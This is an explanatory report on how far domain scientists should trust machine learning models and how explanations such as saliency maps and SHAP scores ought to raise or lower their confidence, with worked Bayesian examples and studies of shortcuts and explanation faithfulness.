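# Trust in machine learning models among domain scientists: when explanations should raise or lower confidence

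## Trust, reliance and the kinds of model explanation

Scientists in many fields use machine learning models to predict things they cannot yet observe or would find slow to measure, such as the path of a cyclone or the illness visible in a chest X-ray. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which a computer sets using past cases. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and a scientist who inspects a large model finds none to read. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the prediction, such as a coloured map of the parts of an image that most influenced it. Research on trust in these models asks how much domain scientists (experts in weather or cells, say, rather than in machine learning) should rely on them, and whether an explanation should raise or lower their confidence. Many of the experiments on expert users recruited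 doctors, so the results may not fully apply to research scientists.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

To build a predictive model, developers collect past cases with known answers and divide them into training data and held-out data. A program runs the model on the training data, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers then test the model on the held-out data. Because the model was not trained on these cases, it would do badly on them if it had only memorised the training data.

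Held-out accuracy can mislead because held-out cases usually come from the same collection as the training cases and share its quirks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a model that sorted messages from internet discussion groups by whether they concerned Christianity or atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where random guessing would give 50%. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out score would have selected the model that did worse on the web pages.

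"Posting" was a shortcut, a signal that predicts the answer in the available data but is not the one the scientist means to use and may fail elsewhere. The move from messages to web pages was a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data people use it on. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021) count this among the points where trust in any data analysis can break down, because the analyst has to assume that results from one limited dataset carry over to other places and times.

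Testing a model on a random split of the data does not show whether it can predict events more extreme than those it was trained on. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) explains that a random split puts similarly extreme storms in both the training and test sets, so the model is never tested on stronger ones. It also cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms.

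Models do not always fail when the data shift, though. Earlier AI weather models, which gave a single forecast, underestimated record-breaking weather. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that give a range of possible outcomes, using temperature and wind records set in 2022 against a 1979–2021 baseline. For heat and cold, the AI models beat the leading physics-based system at almost every lead time and margin. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records got more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same result for record heat and confirmed it with station measurements. Part of the earlier failure came from how the forecasts were scored. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short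 on cases chosen because they turned out extreme. A suspected shift is therefore a reason to test the model on shifted data, where it may do well or badly.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Here, trust means a person's willingness to depend on a model when being wrong would have bad consequences. Reliance is what the person then does with the model's output, whether accepting, adjusting or rejecting it. The distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with other factors affecting whether one leads to the other. For example, an operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than the system saves.

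Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system, and more intention to rely on it, followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-report accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats trustworthiness as a property of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", some stated thing it is supposed to do, if it can fulfil that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's ability to do so causes that trust. In *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (2025), Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, whose team included meteorologists, argue that in practice users judge for themselves whether and when an output deserves trust. That judgement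 varies with time pressure and stakes, they argue, even for a model that meets every official standard. This report needs both accounts, the first for what the model can do and the second for what its user perceives.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the model performs. Lee and See illustrate this with a graph that has the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, and points above it represent overtrust. Their example is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Points below the diagonal represent distrust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

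They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates good systems from poor ones. Someone who trusts a model that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A user whose trust is highly specific can trust a system for one job and doubt it for another, or trust it less when conditions change.

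Reliance on any one output falls into one of four cells.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Nobody can fill in the table at the moment of decision, because the row becomes known only later. The table also simplifies, since scientists often shade a number up or down instead of accepting or rejecting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and describe a more serious limitation. A user who accepts a correct output may have judged the model well, or may already have held the same view. Most of the experiments therefore ask users for their own answer before showing the model's. The researchers can then count how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice (relative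 AI reliance), and how often people whose first answer was right keep it against wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

### Three things to be confident about

A scientist may trust a prediction, the model that made it, or a claim about nature drawn from the model, so the question "Do you trust the model?" is incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished the first two. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of each of the three from tropical cyclones.

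The first example is a single prediction, the track of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025. The physics-based system issues an ensemble, a batch of slightly different forecasts, and its forecasts for Bualoi split into separate clusters a few days out. That split gave a forecaster reason to be unsure about this storm, even if the system had a good general record.

A weather model's behaviour on new data has to be judged over many storms. For about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025, an AI model called FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of storm position than the physics-based system, but it also tended to underestimate peak winds. A meteorologist whose trust was specific, in Lee and See's sense, would trust FGN more for a storm's position than for its strength.

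A researcher makes the claim about nature by treating a relationship in a model's simulated storms as a finding about real ones. One such relationship is that stronger cyclones generally have lower pressure at the centre. After setting aside differences in the overall range of wind and pressure, Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models reproduced the way the two vary together in the reference data. They could check this because they had independent data on the relationship. A researcher who finds a new relationship in a model has no such data to check it against, and Chalumeau and colleagues say that the forecast gains around cyclones show skill but don't identify the physical mechanisms the model learned.

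### The main kinds of explanation

Lee and See name three bases for trust: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A test score gives information about performance, while an explanation gives information about process. Explanations come in several forms. Suppose a model predicts how much a storm's peak wind will rise over the next day.

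A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. In a wind speed forecast, for example, warm sea might add 15 knots and dry air might subtract 3. When the inputs are the pixels of an image or the points of a map, overlaying the scores as colours produces a saliency map. Most attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input with pieces missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and uses the weights as the explanation.

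A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, if the sea had been one degree cooler, the model would have predicted no strengthening of the storm. Explanation by similar examples shows past storms that resemble this one and what became of them. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature scores, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both effects had wide margins of error that came close to zero. If they hold up, examples make people more willing to follow the model whether or not it is right.

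Another option is to use a model simple enough to read without a separate explanation, such as a short decision tree or a sum of five weighted inputs. This works only if the model is small, since a sum with hundreds of terms is no more readable than a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers had applied it to attention weights, numbers inside a language model that seem to show which words it used, until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

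The last kind of explanation, and the easiest to read, is the written rationale, a few sentences of prose giving reasons for the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator is trained on explanations that people wrote. The text it produces resembles a human explanation but is not guaranteed to describe the model.

### A Shapley value worked by hand

SHAP, the attribution method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. Write $F$ for the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ for the model's average output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The score of input $i$ is

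$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output from adding input $i$ to the inputs already known. The fraction weights each change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

If the storm model uses only two inputs, sea temperature and wind shear (the change of wind with height, which tends to tear storms apart), they can be made known in only two orders. With neither known, the model predicts an average rise of 5 knots. The predicted rise is 15 knots when the only known fact is that the sea is warm, 9 when it is that shear is low, and 29 when both are known.

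| Order of arrival | Warm sea adds | Low shear adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sea first, then shear | 15 − 5 = 10 | 29 − 15 = 14 |
| Shear first, then sea | 29 − 9 = 20 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 15 | 9 |

The starting value and the two scores add up to the prediction (5 + 15 + 9 = 29). Warm sea and low shear together add 10 knots more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits those extra 10 knots evenly between the two scores. A reader who sees only "15" and "9" cannot tell that the scores include this combined effect.

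Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive scoring with three properties: the scores sum to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the same uniqueness result. The guarantee covers how the payout is divided, but the scores also depend heavily on how one computes $v(S)$. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so software fills the gap with values from other cases, commonly as if the inputs were independent. If warm seas and low shear usually occur together, some of the filled-in storms will be of a kind that rarely exists, and the scores will partly reflect the model's behaviour on them. The 15 knots also describe the model, not what warming the sea would do to a real storm.

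### Faithfulness and alignment with domain knowledge

An explanation can be judged separately on its faithfulness and its alignment with domain knowledge. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, describe a faithful feature attribution as one where the inputs with the highest scores actually matter to the prediction and those with the lowest actually matter less. Alignment with domain knowledge is how well the explanation matches what experts in the field already believe. Some papers call this "plausibility", while others use that term for a similar idea, how convincing people find the explanation.

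An explanation can be faithful to a model without being aligned with domain knowledge, or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model relied on the snow, so it labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf". Two different saliency maps could be offered to explain that label. A map that highlights the snow is faithful, but it conflicts with what a zoologist knows about wolves. A map that highlights the ears and muzzle matches where a zoologist would look, but it misrepresents the model. For a different model that did use the animal's face, the second map would be both faithful and aligned, and the first would be neither. A zoologist can judge alignment from the map alone, but needs tests on the model to judge faithfulness.

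An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, though the highlights do not describe how the model works. However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that written rationales that scored higher for plausibility also tended to score higher on its measure of faithfulness, though it urged caution because the sample was small.

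Even a faithful explanation can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component highlights some words in a text and a second component bases its answer on those words alone. The highlighting faithfully shows what the second component saw, but the first component could signal the answer through the position of the words, early in the text for one answer and late for the other, while the user reads them for their meaning. A separate program given only the pattern of highlighting, without the words, could correctly guess one such system's verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This shows that the system could have used the pattern but doesn't prove that it did.

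An explanation of a complex model probably can't be perfectly faithful, because an explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or even a given region of inputs, instead of judging it yes or no. An attribution method could then be faithful enough to use on ordinary storms but not on the strongest ones.

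## How far an explanation should move a scientist's confidence

A scientist can treat an explanation as evidence about the model. Sound models and models that rely on a shortcut can both produce a saliency map that matches what experts believe. If one kind does so more often than the other, seeing such a map should change the scientist's confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

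*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) used the same rule to describe how people read saliency maps. It proposes that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose map is most similar. The participants only had to guess what the AI had answered, whereas a scientist has to judge whether the model reached its answer in a way that will keep working.

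### A worked example

Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts which compounds kill a bacterium. The chemist thinks there is a 70% chance that the model uses chemistry, in which case it should work on new kinds of compound, and a 30% chance that it uses a shortcut. The model predicts that a certain compound will kill the bacterium, and a saliency map colours the atoms that contributed most to the prediction. The map counts as aligned if it highlights atoms that chemists already believe matter. Assume, for illustration, that a model that uses chemistry gives an aligned map 90% of the time and a model that uses a shortcut gives one 30% of the time.

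Imagine 100 models in this position. Of the 70 sound ones, 63 give an aligned map and 7 do not. Of the 30 shortcut models, 9 give an aligned map and 21 do not. That makes 72 aligned maps, 63 of them from sound models, so an aligned map should raise the chemist's confidence from 0.70 to 0.875:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{aligned})=\frac{0.9\times 0.7}{0.9\times 0.7+0.3\times 0.3}=0.875$$

Only 7 of the 28 misaligned maps come from sound models, so a misaligned map should lower confidence to 0.25.

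The calculation is quicker in odds. The chemist starts at 7 to 3 in favour of a sound model. An aligned map is three times as probable from a sound model as from a shortcut model (0.9 ÷ 0.3), and multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 7 to 1. A misaligned map is seven times as probable from a shortcut model as from a sound one (0.7 ÷ 0.1), so dividing the starting odds by seven gives 1 to 3. With these numbers, a misaligned map should change the chemist's confidence more than an aligned map does.

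Before seeing the map, the chemist has a 72% chance of ending with a confidence of 0.875 and a 28% chance of ending with 0.25. The average is 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.70, which is the starting confidence. The two are equal whatever numbers one chooses, so an aligned map can raise confidence only if a misaligned map would have lowered it. If every model gave an aligned map, seeing one would not be evidence, and the chemist's confidence would stay at 0.70.

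The figure of 0.875 concerns how the model will behave on new compounds. Confidence in a single prediction moves less. Suppose a sound model is right 90% of the time on an unfamiliar family of compounds, and a shortcut model 50%. Before the scientist sees the map, a prediction there has a 78% chance of being right. An aligned map raises this to 85%, and a misaligned one lowers it to 60%. On familiar compounds, where both kinds of model might be right 90% of the time, learning which kind it is doesn't change confidence in the prediction. A claim about nature, such as that the highlighted atoms kill the bacterium, needs evidence about the bacterium as well as the model.

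*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where a misaligned map was a good reason to lower confidence. The researchers invented rules for which molecules "bind" to a protein, labelled real molecules by those rules and trained neural networks on the labels. One rule required three particular groups of atoms. A network trained on it scored 0.995 on held-out molecules, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every binder ranks above every non-binder. The map scored only 0.70 on a similar scale, which measured whether its highest values fell on the atoms in the rule.

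Either the maps or the network could have been wrong. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules around the atoms that the maps had wrongly highlighted. One small change cut the network's predicted chance of binding from 0.97 to 0.20, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. They found at least one such change for every rule whose maps had scored poorly, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. They could test this because they had written the rules themselves, whereas a chemist studying a real protein can only compare the map with what they believe the rule to be.

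### Choosing the starting confidence

The chemist's 30% for a shortcut may be too low. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a model could predict a compound's activity from who made it. They trained a program on ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their measured effects, to guess a compound's author from its structure. The program chose from 1,815 authors, and its top five guesses included a correct one 60% of the time. A second model received only these guesses and the identity of a protein, and predicted whether the compound was active against that protein. It scored 0.652 on the same scale from chance to perfect, while a model that received the structure scored 0.656.

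Laboratories have favourite targets and kinds of molecule, so knowing who made a compound helps predict whether it works. However, the author guesses came from the structure and still contained much of the information in it, as Blevins and Quigley showed by recovering structural features from them, so the second model may have used some chemistry too. The experiment shows that a shortcut could account for most of the score, but not that ordinary models use it.

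*Clever Materials* (2026) looks for similar shortcuts in five materials science tasks, including predicting battery capacity and solar-cell efficiency. It does so because a model performs equally well on the usual tests whether it has learned chemistry or a pattern in who published what, and researchers seldom test for the second.

A chemist who takes these results seriously might start at 50%. An aligned map would raise that confidence to 75%, and a misaligned map would lower it to 12.5%. After seeing an aligned map, this chemist would be only slightly more confident than the first chemist was before seeing any map.

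### What weakens the evidence

The rates of 90% and 30% depend on the assumptions that the map describes the model well, that nobody chose it because it looked good, and that chemists know what a good map looks like. Relaxing any one of these assumptions gives a much smaller update from the original 70%.

First, an explanation should move confidence less when it is less faithful to the model. Suppose the map reflects the model in only 20% of cases. In the rest, it looks aligned 80% of the time whatever the model does, perhaps because the method tends to pick out groups of atoms that chemists find familiar. A sound model then gives an aligned map 82% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) and a shortcut model 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.2, so an aligned map raises confidence only to 0.73 and a misaligned one lowers it to 0.58.

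For some popular methods, no mathematical guarantee rules out a ratio of 1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and an average output, and which score each input separately when the inputs do not interact. SHAP is one of these. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether the model responds to some suspect input, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Call the user's chance of catching a model that does respond the sensitivity, and the chance of clearing a model that does not the specificity. For flexible models such as neural networks, the theorem states that in the worst case

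$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, so the guaranteed chance of catching a bad model is no higher than the chance of wrongly flagging a good one. A coin flip does as well. For any score and any behaviour near the case of interest, the proof constructs a model with both, which is possible because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from that case.

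This is a worst-case result. A chemist who has reason to think such awkward models are rare can still learn from the map, and the 90% and 30% reflect that kind of belief. Bilodeau and colleagues also checked less extreme cases. For a family of simple curves, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction of effect 25% to 50% of the time, and on trained neural networks SHAP did little better than guessing. For a well-defined question, they recommend changing the input and rerunning the model many times.

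Selection also weakens the evidence. Suppose a colleague runs four attribution methods and shows the chemist only the best-looking map. If the four maps are independent given the kind of model, at least one will look aligned 99.99% of the time for a sound model and 76% of the time for a shortcut model (1 − 0.7⁴). The aligned map should then raise the chemist's confidence to only 0.75, but a chemist who does not know about the other three will raise it to 0.875. Seeing all four maps would be much more informative, since four aligned maps would justify a confidence of 0.995, and one aligned map with three misaligned ones would justify 0.02. Real attribution methods share assumptions and data, so agreement among several maps is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

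The last change is to assume that the chemist works in a poorly understood field, where a sound model may use real chemistry that nobody has described yet. Its map will then look wrong to an expert. If a sound model gives an aligned map only 50% of the time, an aligned map raises confidence to 0.80 and a misaligned one lowers it to 0.63. The misaligned map is now much weaker evidence against the model, because the mismatch may point to a discovery.

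| Assumption | Aligned if sound | Aligned if shortcut | Confidence after aligned map | Confidence after misaligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 30% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Low faithfulness | 82% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Best of four maps | 99.99% | 76% | 0.75 | 0.001 (all four misaligned) |
| Poorly understood field | 50% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Researchers can roughly estimate the real rates by building models they know are sound or unsound. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to that class more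 than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

They compared maps with each other and did not count how many looked aligned, but their results are relevant to both rates. Maps from normal models often highlighted the tag when it was present, even though the models ignored it, so a sound model can easily produce a misaligned map. When the tag was absent, the maps did not clearly show that a model relied on it, so a scientist can easily find nothing suspicious in a shortcut model's map.

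Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median answer without an explanation was 4 for both normal and shortcut models. With saliency maps, it was 4 for normal models and 3 for shortcut models, which was appropriately lower but still well short of rejection. With a list of the training images that had most influenced the model, it was 3 for both, so this explanation made people more cautious but did not help them tell normal models from shortcut models.

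People may miss information that explanations contain. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations could reveal a significant amount about a shortcut that the user did not know of in advance. The likelihood ratio may therefore be well above 1 for a reader who could use everything in an explanation, but close to 1 for an actual reader.

### Warranted trust

A change in confidence can be correct by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* rules out luck by counting trust as warranted only if the model's ability causes it, so that changing the ability would change the trust. Its example is a model with a well-designed interface. Good interfaces often come with good models because developers with large budgets tend to produce both. But if someone trusts the model because of the interface, making the model's predictions worse would not reduce their trust. That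 trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the model's failings cause it.

The paper describes two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. It requires the user to understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning must match the user's beliefs about how the model should reason. In this report's terms, the explanation must be both faithful and aligned with domain knowledge. Someone with no beliefs about good reasoning in the field cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its results on test cases that represent its future use.

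The paper proposes measuring how far trust is warranted by recording a person's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and recording the trust again. In the chemist's case, this would mean replacing a sound model with a shortcut model. In the original example, a chemist who updates by Bayes' rule would have an average confidence of 0.81 with the sound model and 0.44 with the shortcut model. With the low-faithfulness maps, the averages would be 0.71 and 0.69. The swap would barely change the chemist's confidence, so those maps could justify very little trust.

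An explanation can also produce warranted trust in some predictions and warranted distrust in others. The paper's example is a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another, users can accept its answers on the first kind only. This makes its individual predictions useful even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

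### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Confidence matters in practice when it changes what someone does. Suppose the chemist has to decide whether to spend a budget on compounds that the model recommends. The outcome scores 1 if the chemist buys them and the model is sound, 0 if the chemist buys them and the model uses a shortcut, and 0.5 if the money goes elsewhere. At 70% confidence, buying has an expected score of 0.70, so the chemist should buy. With the original map, the chemist buys if the map is aligned and spends the money elsewhere if it is not, which raises the expected score to 0.77. The low-faithfulness map leaves the expected score at 0.70, because confidence ends at 0.73 or 0.58, both above 0.5, and the chemist buys either way.

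Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, built a general method on this idea. They propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision, and they define three values to measure. Two of them, the theoretic and human-complementary values, depend on the score that an ideal agent would achieve. This agent knows the joint distribution, meaning how often every combination of inputs, prediction, explanation and true answer occurs. On seeing some information $v$, it updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action $a$ with the highest expected score. Its average score is

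$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where $s$ is the unknown fact and $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking action $a$ when $s$ is true.

The theoretic value is the ideal agent's score with all the inputs minus its score with no information about the case. It limits what any explanation could achieve by helping people use the inputs better, and it is the same for every explanation of the same task. The human-complementary value is the part of that possible gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is the improvement people actually show when researchers randomly give some of them an explanation.

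Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs an invasive biopsy, using X-rays and blood tests from a large hospital database. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and no biopsy scores 0.5. The patient's information raises the ideal agent's score by about 0.12, or roughly 25%, so explanations have room to help. Each of the four kinds of explanation (LIME, SHAP, a similar case with the same prediction and a similar case with a different one) contained much less value than this on its own, so a doctor would still need information from the X-ray itself to benefit fully. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but the researchers generated the "human" decisions by applying rules to written X-ray reports. No doctors took part, so this figure is weak evidence about doctors and even weaker evidence about research scientists.

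They also reanalysed two earlier experiments with real participants. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and unaided they did little better than someone who knew only how common fakes were. Heatmaps of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps of random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to what the heatmaps showed. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little information to what participants' own decisions already captured, and they changed accuracy by at most 2 points, sometimes for the worse.

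### Why an ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that for their ideal agent the explanation itself is worth nothing. If $X$ is the inputs, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from those two, then

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The proof depends on garbling. Garbling a signal means processing it without any further information about the fact one wants to learn, for example by blurring a photograph or summarising a report. David Blackwell, a statistician, proved in the 1950s that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) states the same rule for communication channels, which are never improved by garbling their output.

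An explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction is a garbling of them, so adding it does not change their value. Anyone who has the inputs and the prediction can generate the explanation by running software that has no access to the true answer, so adding it cannot make them worth more. It cannot make them worth less either, because anyone can discard it.

The same argument applies to the model's prediction, which adds nothing if the agent already has every input the model uses, because the agent could work out the best answer from those inputs. Chemists use predictive models because they cannot do this. The theorem therefore shows that an explanation of this kind helps people by making up for something they could not work out themselves, not that explanations are useless to them.

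Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people an explanation could help. Some cannot read the inputs well, like a doctor who misses details in an X-ray, and may find the explanation easier to interpret. Others form the right beliefs but do not always act on them, and may use the explanation to judge whether to follow the model. A person who knows nothing about how inputs, predictions and correct answers are related gains neither benefit, unless the explanation directly states something like the chance that the prediction is correct. Similarly, a chemist with no idea how often sound and shortcut models give aligned maps has no basis for changing their confidence after seeing one.

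### When the model itself is in doubt

The chemist's map was worth 0.07 in the buying decision even though the chemist reasoned perfectly. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the model is fixed and the inputs and prediction therefore determine the explanation. The chemist does not know which kind of model they have. Attribution methods run the model on altered inputs or examine its internal workings, so two models can make the same prediction for the same compound but give different maps. Because the chemist cannot derive the map from the compound and the prediction, the map is not a garbling of them and can carry new information about the model.

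In one demonstration of this form, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, assigned one of the two at random to each piece of text, and asked which model was used. Because the assignment was random, the answer could not be inferred from the text alone. The explanation described the patterns most active inside the model. Three such patterns carried nearly all the available information, but a third language model, standing in for a human judge, gained only 2 percentage points of accuracy from them. The theorem's premise does not hold for this question, because the internal patterns can differ between the two models even when the text and the output are identical.

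A broader version of the theorem still holds. An explanation computed from the model and the inputs adds nothing for someone who has both and can calculate everything that follows from them. Many scientists have the model, as a file of millions of numbers, but cannot work out what those numbers imply for a new compound. An explanation does part of that calculation for them.

A scientist can also get closer to the ideal agent on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. If a chemist has thousands of tested compounds similar to the current one, a computer can estimate how often the model is right about such compounds, and an explanation map adds little about the single prediction. No such record exists for a new family of compounds. The joint distribution may be different for that family, and the old test results are equally consistent with a sound model and one that relies on a shortcut.

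Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed that information from inside a model can help in that situation. They trained 270 small neural networks to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a rule that checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as a rule that also checked for proper nesting. Every network scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On new strings with equal numbers but faulty nesting, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, a difference that could not have been predicted from the accuracy scores.

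Li and colleagues found that networks' attention patterns, recorded only on familiar strings, could predict how the networks would handle new ones. Networks with a component that tracked where nesting broke down usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Yet when the researchers disabled these components, they found that some had been working against the rule. The pattern predicted the networks' behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produced it. An explanation can therefore be useful evidence about new data even if it describes the mechanism poorly. The researchers needed a large collection of networks to learn this, and they had to be able to check how those networks behaved on new strings. A chemist with a single model has no such collection.

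*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found a less encouraging result for text classifiers whose training encouraged them to rely on words that people consider relevant. The plausibility of their attributions, on familiar or new text, had no clear correlation with how well they classified new text. Training that rewards plausible attributions makes them more common among all the models, including the poor ones, so it may have an effect similar to choosing the best of four maps.

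The two studies also looked for different things. Li and colleagues looked for a pattern that would distinguish two specific rules they had in mind, while the text study tested whether attributions resembled human judgement in general. A scientist is likely to learn more by first naming the suspected shortcut and working out what the map would look like if the model used it. Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions could confirm a model's reliance on a visible shortcut that the user already suspected. But when they warned participants about possible shortcuts, only one of the three kinds of explanation led people to reject the faulty model. That method scores how much the model relies on a concept the user has named, such as the hospital tag.

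## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation that would look the same for any model provides no evidence about the one being explained, but such explanations are hard to spot by eye. An edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph, does not use the model at all, yet its pictures look much like the saliency maps that some popular methods produce. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the two and proposes a test of whether a map depends on the model.

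### Scrambling the model

The test starts with a trained image network, which consists of layers of adjustable numbers called weights, and a saliency map for one image. The researcher replaces the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputes the map, then does the same for each earlier layer in turn until all the weights are random. At each stage, the researcher compares the new map with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same throughout does not depend on that learning.

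The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed. GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers, also passed. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random.

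In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided BackProp's maps for these networks still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily mistake that for a sensible explanation.

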